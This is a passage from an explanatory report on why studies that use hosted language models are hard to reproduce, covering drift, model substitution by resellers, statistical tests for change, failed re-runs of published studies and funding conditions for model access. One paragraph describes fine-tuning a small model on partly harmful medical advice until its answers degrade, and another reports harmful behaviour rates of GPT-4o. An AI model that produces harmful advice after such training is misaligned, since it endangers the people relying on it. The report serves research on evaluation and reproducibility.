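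They then rescored the saved outputs of 37 language models from HELM, a public benchmark that was about six months old. Only 13 models' toxicity scores changed, but that moved 24 models in the ranking, and one OpenAI model went from 35th place to 23rd. HELM had added models at different times and kept their old scores, so the ranking mixed scores from several versions of the API. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend using the same API version to rescore every text being compared.

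The newspaper team faces the same danger. If it had labelled the 2014 articles in one month and the 2024 articles in another, a model update in between could have produced the whole six-point rise. Labelling all 10,000 articles in random order over a few days spreads the effect of any change evenly over both years. The team should also relabel the same few hundred articles from time to time to check whether the model has changed.

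### Hidden parts and substituted models

A model's answers can change while its weights stay fixed, because the provider can alter its own instructions, filters or default settings. For example, the hidden date that OpenAI adds to some prompts changes every day. An updated filter may block different articles, so the team should publish the number of missing labels for each year.

Default settings can affect a model's answers as much as its weights do. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small reasoning model, on medical advice that was partly subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, the model's answers looked normal until 90% of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. If a provider shortened a hosted model's default reasoning time, a researcher could easily conclude that the model itself had been replaced.

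The access route can have a large effect too. Kirgis and colleagues compared ChatGPT's website with the API models that OpenAI offers for studying the website's behaviour. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, and on the website it referred the simulated user to outside help 40 times as often. For GPT-5 the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. The website also has a router, software that chooses which model answers and moves sensitive conversations to a reasoning model. Kirgis and colleagues point out that researchers cannot test the router at scale through the API.

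Some researchers buy access from an intermediary, which may not serve the model it claims to. Cai and colleagues describe why an intermediary might make a substitution. It can save money by running a smaller model or a quantized copy, whose weights have been rounded to fewer digits. When demand is high, it may also divert requests to whichever model has spare capacity.

It is hard for outsiders to detect when a company has replaced a model with a different one or a quantized copy. Asking the model its name doesn't work, because a hidden instruction can make it give a false one and a quantized copy gives the same name as the original. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish text written by quantized copies from text written by the originals, but the classifiers did no better than chance. Benchmarks didn't help much either: one quantized copy of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on a general-knowledge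 test, against 78.2% for the original. Log probabilities reveal more, but an auditor has to compare them with those from a trusted copy of the model, and nobody outside the company has such a copy of a closed model.

Researchers who have a trusted copy of a model can detect differences by statistically comparing many of its answers with those from a service. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from four Llama models on commercial APIs with answers from the weights that Meta had published. For 11 of 31 services, the distribution of answers was measurably different. That does not prove deception, since a company may quantize a model openly or run it on software that rounds differently. The method also misses partial substitution. When Cai and colleagues used a quantized copy for one answer in five, the test flagged the mixture hardly more often than it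 would flag a service that substituted nothing. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tries to detect partial substitution with a test that also estimates what share of requests a reseller diverts.

Substitution has probably already affected published research. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer closed models in countries where the developers don't sell them, often at a discount. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 papers. Of 92 projects that used a language-model API at two leading 2024 conferences, 21 relied on at least one shadow API.

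Zhang and colleagues then tested eight models through each of three of these services. They sent all 24 combinations a set of probing questions and compared the answers with those of known models. In 11 cases, the answers best matched a different model from the one advertised. On two services, the model advertised as "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. The newspaper team's gpt-5-mini seemed genuine on two services, but the third appeared to serve the larger GPT-5 instead.

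When Zhang and colleagues tested the method on services whose real model they knew, it wrongly flagged a service running the genuine model 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 genuine services would produce about one false alarm, so 11 mismatches are strong evidence of substitution, though not proof in any single case. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API, while the model sold under that name by the three resellers scored about 37%. It passed the identity check on all three, so substitution isn't the only possible problem.

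Researchers can avoid most of this risk by using the developer's own API or a cloud company that documents its route. If neither is available, a colleague with official access can run a few hundred of the same items for comparison. Secure hardware that certifies which software and weights are running would give a stronger guarantee, but the provider has to install it. In a test by Cai and colleagues, it slowed a server handling 64 simultaneous requests by less than 3%.

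### Telling noise from drift

Suppose the newspaper team checks its model against 500 articles that people have labelled by hand. In October it gets 80% right, and in May, with the same articles and the same prompt, 74%. The usual test for two percentages divides the gap by the amount that chance would typically produce. The average of the two scores is 77%, so:

z = (0.80 − 0.74) / √(0.77 × 0.23 × 2/500) ≈ 2.25

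By convention, a value above 1.96 counts as statistically significant. If nothing had changed, a gap this large in either direction would turn up about 2.4% of the time.

But this formula treats the two sets of answers as independent, as if the team had drawn 500 new articles in May. It therefore also allows for chance differences in difficulty between two sets of articles, which can't occur when the articles are the same. Wang calls this source of variation data noise and separates it from prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same question.

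A paired test compares the two results for each article and counts only the articles whose result changed. If b articles went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right, McNemar's test gives z = (b − c) / √(b + c). If the model hasn't changed, a change in either direction is equally likely. The drop from 80% to 74% means b exceeds c by 30, but the strength of the evidence depends on b + c, the total number of articles whose result changed.

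| Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | z |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 5 | 4.74 |
| 65 | 35 | 3.00 |
| 104 | 74 | 2.25 |

The last row shows the result expected if the two runs were unrelated, in which case the paired test gives the same result as the ordinary one. A model's answers to the same article are usually much more alike than that, so the paired test gives a clearer result from the same data. Averaging several answers per item makes the result clearer still. For a benchmark of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 percentage points before an unpaired test can distinguish them. The required difference falls to 8 points with a paired test, and to 2 to 4 points if answers are also averaged.

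McNemar's test misses changes that cancel out. If 60 of 500 articles go from right to wrong and another 60 go from wrong to right, z is zero and accuracy stays at 80%, although nearly a quarter of the results have changed. The null test can detect such changes because it uses the disagreement between two runs on the same day as a baseline. If those runs disagree on 20 articles and a run seven months later disagrees with them on 120, something has changed, even if average accuracy is the same.

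The items also have to be independent of one another. Kaplan asks each question in six wordings and counts them as one unit, because the answers tend to change together. Newspapers print the same agency report under different headlines, so the team should also count those copies as one article. Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. A team that tests for drift every week at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 weeks.

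A statistically significant change in a model's labels can be too small to affect a study's conclusion. Suppose a second team relabels the 5,000 articles from 2024, and 90 go from "hostile" to "not hostile" while 60 go the other way. Then z is 2.45, which is good evidence that the model or the service has changed, but the share of hostile articles has fallen by only 0.6 points, too little to erase the published rise of six points.

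An insignificant result also doesn't show that nothing changed. Kaplan recommends stating how large a change the test could have missed. If 20 of the 500 hand-labelled articles go from right to wrong and another 20 go from wrong to right, the measured change in accuracy is zero, with a 95% margin of about 2.5 percentage points either way. The team can therefore rule out a larger change but not a smaller one.

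### What a fixed snapshot removes

Requesting the same dated snapshot every time prevents drift caused by new weights. That probably covers the largest changes described here, including the GPT-4 result from 2023 and perhaps the jump in the bandgap study. It wouldn't help with the Perspective API as Pozzobon and colleagues found it, because users couldn't request a specific version.

A dated snapshot does not remove the randomness in word choice, so researchers have to average it out over repeated runs. Rounding errors also remain unless the provider adopts software like Thinking Machines'. Hidden instructions, filters, routers and default settings can still change. An intermediary can also accept a request for a dated snapshot and send it to a different model or version.

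If a second team re-runs the newspaper study on the right snapshot and gets a rise of two points, a paired test can show that this is more than noise, but not whether a filter, a hidden instruction or a default setting caused the difference. The team needs the provider's record of what it changed and when to find the cause.

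## What happened when researchers tried to re-run published studies

To repeat a study, a second team needs the original code, data and prompts as well as the model. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 software-engineering articles from two leading conferences held in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI models, but only 18 of the 69 came with code and data that looked complete. The researchers could run only five of those 18 studies. They partly reproduced two and could not reproduce the other three.

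The team tried to reproduce only 18 of the 85 articles. Some later papers misstate this design by citing the result as evidence that none of the 85 is reproducible. The team excluded 16 articles that did not use OpenAI's models and 51 whose shared materials were missing or visibly incomplete. It did not ask the original authors for help, partly to avoid bias, so some of the missing files may still exist.

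### Five experiments, run again

The team ran each of the five experiments up to 30 times, or until it had spent about $500. It then calculated the range that held 95% of its own results and checked whether the published figures fell within it.

| Task in the original study | Version in the second run | Published figures inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Translating programs into other languages | gpt-4-0613 (the paper said only "GPT-4") | Neither of the two tested |
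| Summarising code | gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 (no version given) | None |
| Writing text-search patterns | gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 (the paper named a June 2023 version) | 5 of 26 |
| Finding security flaws | gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 (no version given) | About two thirds |
| Sorting entries in log files | Apparently the original version | 25 of 32 |

In the first four rows, the second team may have tested a different model version than the original authors did, and in the third row it certainly did. Those results therefore can't show that the behavior of a single model version changed over time, or that the original authors made a mistake.

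The translation study has the largest gap. It reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of programs written in Python, but the second team's best run reached only 56%. Random variation can't explain that difference. A different GPT-4 version or the software for running the translated programs, which the second team had to assemble itself, might explain it.

The conclusion of the code-summary study also changed. The original team had proposed adding extra information about the code to each prompt. In the re-run, this still slightly improved summaries of Java code, but it worsened summaries of Python and PHP code. The second team couldn't repeat most of the original experiments because those experiments used code-davinci-002, a Codex model that had been withdrawn.

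"Fully reproduced" is a hard standard to meet when a paper reports many figures, because each figure has roughly a 5% chance of falling outside the range even if nothing has changed. If the log-file study's 32 figures were independent, all of them would fall inside the range only 19% of the time. Several of its seven misses were also tiny, such as a published score of 0.857 where the re-runs gave at least 0.862.

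Noisy results, by contrast, can make a published figure too easy to reproduce. In the security study, the precision of one prompt (the share of flagged programs that really contain a flaw) varied between 50% and 82% over the 30 runs, so almost any plausible published figure would have counted as reproduced. Angermeir and colleagues themselves advise caution about calling that study reproducible.

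### Why most of the code would not run

For the 18 articles that they tried to run, Angermeir and colleagues list the following problems. One article can have several.

| Problem | Articles | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing scripts or other files | 6 | Authors |
| Unstated or conflicting versions of software libraries | 6 | Authors |
| Errors in the code | 5 | Authors |
| Withdrawn models | 5 | Provider |
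| Incomplete instructions | 4 | Authors |
| Materials that would not run | 2 | Authors |
| No way to recover from errors in long runs | 2 | Authors |
| Withdrawn outside API | 1 | The API's operator |

Withdrawn models affected two of the five studies that ran and three of the 13 that didn't. Those three also had at least one other problem on the list, so bringing back the old models would not have been enough to make any of the 13 run. The other problems can often be fixed, though. The team got several of the five working studies to run by installing older libraries or rewriting missing code, but it could do nothing about a retired model.

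Authors were also responsible for most of the failures at the screening stage. Of the 85 articles, 35 came without code or data, and another 15 had materials too incomplete to recover. Eight identified the model only as "ChatGPT" or "LLM", and 35 did not report their prompts.

Conferences award badges to encourage better materials. A year after the awards, half of the articles with a badge for reusable materials did not meet its requirements. Most of the materials Angermeir and colleagues reviewed had not changed since the conferences, so either the original reviewers missed the faults or the libraries and services that the code relied on had changed.

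### Defects in shared materials since 2023

A larger survey suggests that researchers have become better at sharing code but not at recording versions. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues, 2025) inspected 640 papers from 2020 to 2025 and their online materials, without re-running the experiments. Access or licensing problems affected 35.9% of the papers, missing or unusable code 35.5%, missing version information 32.2%, and an incomplete description of the software or hardware 21.1%. Problems with model details, data or written instructions each affected fewer than 10%. Only 13.3% of the papers had no defect.

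The share of papers with code problems fell from 44.1% in 2023 to 22.8% in 2024, then rose to 31.4% in 2025. Between 2023 and 2025, access and licensing problems rose from 28.7% to 40.2%, and missing version information rose from at most 30% to 40.8%.

Part of this trend may come from the choice of papers. Up to January 2024 the sample includes many journals, conferences and preprints, while the later papers come only from three top conferences, all of which review shared materials. That alone could have reduced the number of papers without code. It is less likely to explain the rise in missing versions, because stricter conferences should have fewer of them. In 2025, versioning defects were also more common in papers with a badge (half of 34) than in papers without one (39%).

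The access category is too broad to show how many studies would benefit from guaranteed model access. It includes papers that rely on a commercial API, but also papers that don't state a licence for their own code, which an author can fix in minutes.

### Labelling the same texts again

In a test closer to the newspaper study, political scientists Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024) had the same models label the same texts repeatedly over several months. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) reports that the labels varied substantially, enough to affect the size and statistical significance of the effects the researchers estimated from them. It also reports that the models' labels varied more than those of paid online workers, except for the labels from an open-weight Llama model on the researchers' own computer,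 which varied less.

The Llama result fits the idea that changes by the provider cause part of the variation. It doesn't prove this, because models also differ in how much they vary between runs.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that Barrie and colleagues compared several models with only one pool of human workers, when several pools might have disagreed more. This is a fair objection to the claim that people are more consistent, but it does not explain the variation within each hosted model.

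Timoneda and Vallejo Vera would judge a second run by whether its results fall within a margin fixed in advance, such as two standard deviations of the original runs. This does not require identical labels, but it can be too strict for a very stable model. They ran the open-weight model Gemma 4 three times on political advertisements and obtained F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Two standard deviations of these scores is about 0.002, so a second team that got 0.510 would fail, although the difference would hardly matter. The scores also show that a model can be very consistent and still make many mistakes.

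### Putting another model in its place

If a study used a model only as a research tool and that model is no longer available, a second team can replicate the study with a newer or open-weight model.

*Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a political-science study whose findings held when the researchers re-ran it. They had models read party manifestos and score each party's position on six issues, including immigration and economic policy. The scores typically correlated with those from expert surveys at 0.87 to 0.92. When the researchers repeated the work three months later with the same models, the new scores correlated with the old ones at above 0.95. The results also stayed consistent when they switched to the open-weight models DeepSeek, Llama and Gemma.

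Correlation does not detect a uniform shift in scores. If a new model placed every party one point further to the right, its scores would still correlate perfectly with the old ones. The shift would not affect comparisons between parties scored by the same model, but it would distort comparisons of old scores from one model with new scores from another.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, found that conclusions often depend on the choice of model. They had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social-science studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses twice, once with the human labels and once with a model's. The two conclusions differed for about 31% of the hypotheses with the strongest models and for half with small ones. The most common difference was that the model's labels hid an effect that the human labels showed.

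Baumann and colleagues put together the hypotheses themselves and treated the human labels as correct, so their result does not mean that 31% of published findings would fail. The models they tested are also at least a year old, and better models made fewer errors in the tests, though none was error-free.

The risk also varied greatly between studies. It was 5% for detecting humour but above 65% for some models on political ideology and on how a text frames an issue. For results close to the usual threshold of statistical significance, it approached 70%. Differences between parties are often large enough to be far from that threshold, which may explain why Benoit and colleagues saw such stable results. The newspaper team's six-point rise is also far from it, more than six standard errors above zero. However, a model could produce such a rise just by misreading the language of 2014 more often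 than that of 2024, and a substitute model might make the same mistake.

A second team could also pick the substitute that gives the answer it wants. For 68.3% of the real differences that Baumann and colleagues tested, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect in the wrong direction. *Language Model Hacking*, a commentary on their work, notes that a team at Purdue University also found considerable room for such manipulation. The second team should therefore choose its model and prompt before it sees any results.

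Researchers can also choose a substitute by testing it against human labels. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, compared seven models on nine labelling tasks from management research. They looked for open-weight substitutes in five tasks where a closed model had done best, and in each task at least one open-weight model showed no statistically detectable difference in accuracy from the closed model.

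That doesn't show that the models are equally good, because the researchers had human labels for only 200 to 300 documents per task. If two models each label about 70% of 250 documents correctly, an ordinary test can't distinguish a gap of less than about eight percentage points from chance. In a task about the purpose of customer-service messages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.427 and the best open-weight model scored 0.251, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement with people and 1 means perfect agreement. The gap was much smaller for sorting business proposals, where GPT-4o scored 0.605 and Llama 3.3 scored 0.566.

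### Which failures guaranteed access would cure

In this table, counts out of 85 and 18 come from Angermeir and colleagues, and counts out of 640 from Siddiq and colleagues.

| Cause | Evidence | Who could have prevented it | Would guaranteed access have cured it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing code or data | 50 of 85 articles had none or too little | Authors | No |
| Missing prompts | 35 of 85 articles, and 199 of 640 papers lacked the exact wording | Authors | No |
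| Unnamed version | 10 of the 18 sets of code | Authors | Partly: a second team could try each old version |
| Retired model | 5 of 18 | Provider, or authors by choosing an open-weight model | Yes, if the model keeps running |
| Drift | Repeated labelling in political science | Provider | Only if access covers a fixed version and the software around it |
| Cost | The budget limited one of the five re-runs | Provider or funder | Only if access is free or cheap enough |

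Trying each old version of a model is a poor substitute for knowing which one the original study used, because if one of four versions matches the published figure, it may match by chance. Testing four versions also costs about four times as much as testing one.

Cost was a minor obstacle for most of these studies. Thirty runs cost between $30 and $40 in four of the five cases. The translation study cost about $30 per run even though the team repeated only part of it, and they stopped after 15 runs. Angermeir and colleagues mention another experiment that can cost up to $600 per run.

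### How far the results apply to other fields

Five studies are too few to estimate how many papers in software engineering are reproducible, let alone in other fields. Even if 45% of such studies were fully reproducible, a random sample of five would contain no fully reproducible studies about 5% of the time. The sample also wasn't random. All five studies used OpenAI models, and Angermeir and colleagues picked the articles from the second conference because they had a badge, so those articles should have been easier to run than average.

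The causes of failure probably differ by field. Software-engineering experiments often compile and test programs in several languages, so they depend on many libraries that can break. The newspaper team's program only sends articles to a model and stores the labels. If the code were lost, another programmer could rewrite it in an afternoon from the prompt and the model's name, so missing code would matter less than a missing prompt or model version.

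The audits of retired models in medicine and language technology did not test whether the papers' code still runs, so they can't show how many of the studies would become reproducible if providers restored the models.

The problem is probably smaller in economics. According to *Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World*, economists' use of online systems is "astonishingly small", and most of their analysis still runs on local computers. Those who use APIs mainly collect or code data with them and can save the output. Another economist can then repeat the statistical analysis from the saved data without access to the model.

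## Three ways to tie funding to model access

The proposal to tie funding to model access has no agreed text, but it comes in three forms. A developer condition requires a company that takes public money, computing time or contracts to open its model to outside researchers. Bundled access means that a funder obtains access from a developer and includes it with its grants. A grantee condition requires researchers who take a grant to use only models that others will be able to run later.

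| | Developer condition | Bundled access | Grantee condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the terms | A government or an owner of computers | A research funder and a developer, by agreement | A research funder |
| Who must comply | The developer | The developer | The researcher |
| Penalty for a breach | Loss of compute, payments or contracts | Loss of the partnership | Loss of later payments or future grants |
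| Who checks | The agency that made the award | The funder, through its grantees | Reviewers and grant officers |
| Main weakness | Large developers can do without the award | Later teams have no grant | Researchers can't make a company keep a model running |
| In use | No known case | Yes, without a promise to keep models available | No known case |

### Structured access and the shared platform

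The developer condition grew out of an idea about safety. In *Structured Access* (2022), Shevlane asked how developers could let people use AI systems without letting them misuse or alter the systems. Publishing only part of a system is a poor solution. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use all of it.

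Under structured access, the developer controls who uses a model and for what, but can still let approved outsiders do more than send it questions. For example, a researcher could write a program that analyses the model's inner workings, and the developer could run it and return the results without revealing the weights.

This arrangement can help or harm reproducibility. Shevlane sees an advantage in letting a developer withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights. The same control allows a company to retire a model that published studies depend on. Shevlane also suggests that governments could require a minimum level of access for outside researchers, and that a central organisation could host many developers' models. Such a host could keep old versions running after their developers stopped offering them.

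*Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, by Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane, applied the idea to public funding in 2022. Congress had ordered a task force to design a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give academics computing time and data. The paper argued that the NAIRR should offer models too. Researchers would reach many models through one API and pay from their NAIRR budgets. The paper estimated that a published study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 had needed less than $100 of API use. The government could have given each of the country's 19,000 AI doctoral students $500 of API use for $9.5 million, about the cost of training one large model at the time.

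They expected that persuading developers to take part would be the hardest step. They suggested paying companies, and offering government agencies compute or data in exchange for opening their own models. They also suggested that NAIRR "create an expectation" that models trained on its computers be available through the platform. This is a mild form of the developer condition, since an expectation is weaker than a contract. They proposed starting with academic developers, who are more willing to share.

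Reproducibility depends a lot on whose computers run the model. If NAIRR held a model's weights, it could serve the model for as long as it had the money. If it only passed requests on to the developer, the model would disappear from the platform when the developer shut it down. Anderljung and colleagues allowed for both arrangements and thought that many developers would want to keep control of their models. They proposed no minimum period of access because they wanted to let academics study and build on the newest models.

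### What NAIRR offers now

NAIRR opened as a pilot in 2024 under the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research. According to NSF, the pilot had supported more than 800 projects by September 2026. NSF is now turning it into a lasting programme. Bruch (2026) reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million over five years to run NAIRR's operations centre.

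Developers take part voluntarily, and NSF lists what they pledged during the pilot. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and the effects of AI on society, plus up to $250,000 for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions. Anthropic offered API access to ten researchers working on climate change. Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits, along with access to OpenAI's models through its own service. None of the listed pledges requires a company to open a model in return for public compute. Because the companies are the donors, NSF has little to take away from one that retires a model early.

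A condition on the use of NAIRR's own computers would hardly affect the largest developers either. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a set of training slides from September 2025 (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), lists about 1,360 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation across the federally funded systems. The developer xAI opened a cluster with 100,000 of these chips in 2024. The condition would mostly bind academics who train smaller models, and they must already share their project results openly.

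NAIRR can also be too slow for a second team that wants to re-run a study. Suppose the team had applied for OpenAI credits on the day the newspaper study came out, 87 days before the model used in the study was shut down. A full application can take three months, and setting up access takes another one to three weeks, so the model could have been gone before the team sent its first request. NAIRR also has a short application for projects of up to three months, which it decides on within two weeks. That would leave enough time if OpenAI's credits were available through the short application.

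Applicants who request company resources also cannot hide their plans from the companies. According to Michael and Middelkoop, the committee that matches approved projects to resources includes a representative of every resource provider. Researchers can ask to stay hidden from companies only if all the resources they request are government-funded. A team that wants OpenAI credits to test whether an OpenAI model is politically biased therefore has to accept that OpenAI may learn of the project in advance. This weakens NAIRR as a model for independent access, though it doesn't prove that a company has ever blocked a critical project.

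In 2026, an AI safety researcher suggested a private version of the developer condition. Outside groups would buy a large data centre, perhaps for a billion dollars, and rent it to an AI company only if the company gave them its best internal models. The aim is to let them use the same tools as the company's staff. The groups might have to own the chips and hire the guards themselves, because a company that already controlled the compute could break the contract. For reproducibility, the groups would have to ask for old models instead, which the company may value less and so give up more easily.

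### Access that comes with the grant

Schmidt Sciences, a charity founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, provides the clearest example of bundled access. In February 2025, it announced $10 million for 27 projects on the safety of language models, an average of about $370,000 each. According to Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), the grantees also received API access from OpenAI and computing support from the non-profit Center for AI Safety.

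Schmidt Sciences has continued to offer model access with its funding, and has made the grants larger. Its 2026 call for proposals offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in another, for projects of one to three years. Applicants could also get API credits with "frontier model providers", the companies with the most advanced models.

This saves each research team from negotiating with a company on its own. A funder with 27 projects can also notice when several lose access at once, and it has a contact at the company who can do something about it. Bundled access benefits the grantee, but it creates no duty to the grantee's readers. Neither the 2025 announcement nor the 2026 call includes a promise to keep a model available after the grant ends or provides access for a second team that wants to check the results.

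A funder could extend the bundle to other teams at little cost. In four of the five re-runs by Angermeir and colleagues, 30 repetitions of an experiment cost between $30 and $40. One percent of an average 2025 Schmidt Sciences grant, or $3,700, would pay for the tokens in more than 90 re-runs of that size. But the funder would also have to get the company to keep the snapshot running, which is a much larger request than a donation of credits.

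Bundled access can make researchers dependent on the company they study. The 2025 grantees include Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who sits on OpenAI's board and so would not count as independent in research on OpenAI's models. Other grantees would count as independent as long as OpenAI had no say over their questions or results. A funder can protect grantees by choosing the projects itself and buying credits from several companies, so that no single company can punish a critical team by cutting off its access.

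### Rules for the researchers

A grantee condition needs no agreement with a developer, because the funder sets the rule for its own researchers. It tells them which models they may use, as it already tells them what data to share.

No funder is known to require grantees to use models that others can re-run, although a small programme could have such a rule without attracting attention. Existing rules on AI mostly concern other matters. Grand Challenges, a programme backed by the Gates Foundation, has asked applicants who plan to use language models to describe the risks and possible bias. The European Commission's *Updated guidance on generative AI in research* makes non-binding recommendations on accountability and transparency. NLnet, a Dutch foundation, comes closer because it has rules on generative AI and requires grantees to release their own software under an open licence, but the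 licence requirement does not extend to the models they use.

NSF regulates data closely but not the choice of model. NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2026) requires grantees to share all the data behind a publication when the publication appears, unless NSF has approved an exception. If NSF had funded the newspaper team, a sceptic could probably have obtained the model's labels and counted the mistakes, but the team could still have used a model that was about to be retired.

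The US government has also made reproducibility an official goal. President Trump's executive order of 23 May 2025, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, lists "reproducible" first among nine properties of good science. It directs agencies to publish the models and source code behind scientific information that has a clear and substantial effect on important policies.

The order covers only information in the agency's possession, so it doesn't guarantee access to the AI models an agency uses. If an agency used gpt-5-mini to sort public comments on a new regulation, it would have the prompts, the code and the labels, while OpenAI would have the weights. The agency could publish everything it had and still leave outsiders unable to repeat the sorting. The order also exempts confidential business information. Its rules bind agency staff and, where practicable, contractors, but don't mention grant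 recipients.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) extended the policy to outside research a month later. OSTP (2025) uses "replicability" and "reproducibility" the other way round, with "replicability" meaning repeating a study with the same methods and conditions and "reproducibility" meaning testing the hypothesis in several ways. Under OSTP (2025), agencies should require data-sharing plans in grant applications, encourage researchers to deposit data and code, and make "analytical tools" public where that is feasible and lawful. A language model could count as an analytical tool, but a grantee has no legal way to publish OpenAI's weights, so the clause doesn't oblige anyone to avoid closed models.

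An agency could still cite the order as a reason to adopt a condition on grantees. So far the order seems to have changed little. The American Institute of Physics found that agencies' plans to carry it out largely continue or expand long-standing policies. NSF has left its review criteria unchanged and says only that reviewers may note when a proposal fits the order's principles.

A strict grantee condition, such as requiring that a model stay available for two years after publication, would exclude nearly every commercial model. OpenAI and Anthropic give far less notice than that before retiring a model, so no researcher could show in advance that one of their current models will meet the requirement. In practice, grantees would have to use open-weight models. That might be acceptable for the newspaper study, but it would make no sense for a study of whether ChatGPT leans left, because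 the funder would be refusing to pay for research on the products that most people use. A sensible funder would exempt studies of closed models themselves and ask those teams to save the models' outputs instead.

This condition is also hard to enforce. Before making the last payment, a grant officer can check whether a dataset is online, but not whether a model will still be running two years after publication. By then the grant is over, and the researcher can't do anything if the model is gone. *Blank Checks for Black Boxes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, also warns that US agencies may fail to screen out applicants who exaggerate what their AI can do or don't disclose that they use it. For these reasons, a funder would do better to check the choice of model when it reviews the proposal than to punish researchers for a company's later decision.

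### When a developer would accept

A company that is free to refuse will accept an access condition if it expects to gain more than it loses:

A + B > C + L

Here A is the value of the award to the developer, and B is the value of any side benefits, such as a better reputation. C is the cost of providing the access. L is the expected loss from mishaps, which is the probability of each one multiplied by the damage it would do.

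Suppose a funder offers a company $5 million to keep an old model available to researchers, at a cost to the company of $2 million. The company estimates a 1% chance that the access leads to a leak of trade secrets or a scandal that costs it $500 million, so the expected loss L is $5 million. Its total expected cost is $7 million, and it will accept only if the side benefits are worth more than $2 million. If it puts the risk at 3%, they must be worth more than $12 million. Nobody can measure this probability well, yet raising the estimate by two percentage points adds $10 million to the expected loss, which is twice the award.

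Awards for AI research are also tiny compared with the income of the largest developers. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, calculated that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion by July 2026. That is about $11 million an hour.

| Award or purchase | Size | Time for OpenAI and Anthropic to take in as much |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o credits in a sample NAIRR application | $16,000 | 5 seconds |
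| Average Schmidt Sciences safety grant, 2025 | $370,000 | 2 minutes |
| Large Schmidt Sciences grant, 2026 | $5 million | 26 minutes |
| NAIRR operations centre, five years | $35 million | 3 hours |
| US defence contract with one AI developer, 2025 (maximum) | $200 million | 18 hours |
| Data centre that outside groups might buy | $1 billion | 4 days |

The table shows the scale of what funders could offer developers. Developers now stand to lose less than these amounts, because most of the money goes to researchers and universities. A company that spends heavily may also care about a contract that is small relative to its revenue, since revenue is not profit. Even so, an ordinary research grant is unlikely to persuade OpenAI or Anthropic to do something it considers risky.

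Government contracts offer more leverage. The US Defense Department agreed a contract worth up to $200 million with OpenAI in June 2025, and contracts of the same size with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. A developer would find it harder to refuse research access if a contract of that size required it. But the department buys AI for its own purposes, and to require access it would have to risk losing a supplier for the sake of academic reproducibility.

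The data-centre plan is weaker than it looks from its price, because A is only the advantage over the company's next best offer. A company that rents a billion dollars' worth of computing at the market price gains nothing if it can rent the same amount elsewhere at that price. If chips were so scarce that the company would pay $100 million more than the outside groups charged, A would be $100 million. But the groups could have charged that extra $100 million, so in effect they would be paying it for access.

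A grantee condition puts slight, indirect pressure on developers, who lose customers if they don't offer lasting access. If each of the 20,575 closed-model papers that Dong and colleagues counted had spent $500 on API use, the total would be about $10 million over eight years, less than OpenAI and Anthropic now take in in an hour. Even if the true average were twenty times higher, a boycott by the whole field would cost these companies very little.

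The inequality is different for small developers. A $1 million award is a fifth of annual revenue for a start-up that brings in $5 million, so the start-up may well agree to keep an old model running. A university team that depends on public compute has even less choice. Unfortunately, nearly all the closed-model papers that Dong and colleagues found use OpenAI's models.

With the largest companies, then, funders have to rely mainly on B, or find ways to reduce C and L. Anderljung and colleagues mention several side benefits. Outsiders may find faults that the company can fix, and customers may trust its claims more if independent researchers have checked them. They also suggest that strong cybersecurity on the shared platform would ease fears about intellectual property, which would reduce L. A group of large funders could add to B by publishing which companies keep their models available.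 Even a company that doesn't need their money might care about a poor rating from the main science funders of several countries.

A company gains more trust when it can't choose who tests its models, but it also faces a higher risk of damaging results. This may be why companies prefer to donate credits through programmes that let them pick the recipients or the topics.

### What the law already requires

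Unlike funding conditions, legal duties bind a company even if it turns down an award. Two sets of European rules already give outsiders some access to technology companies' systems.

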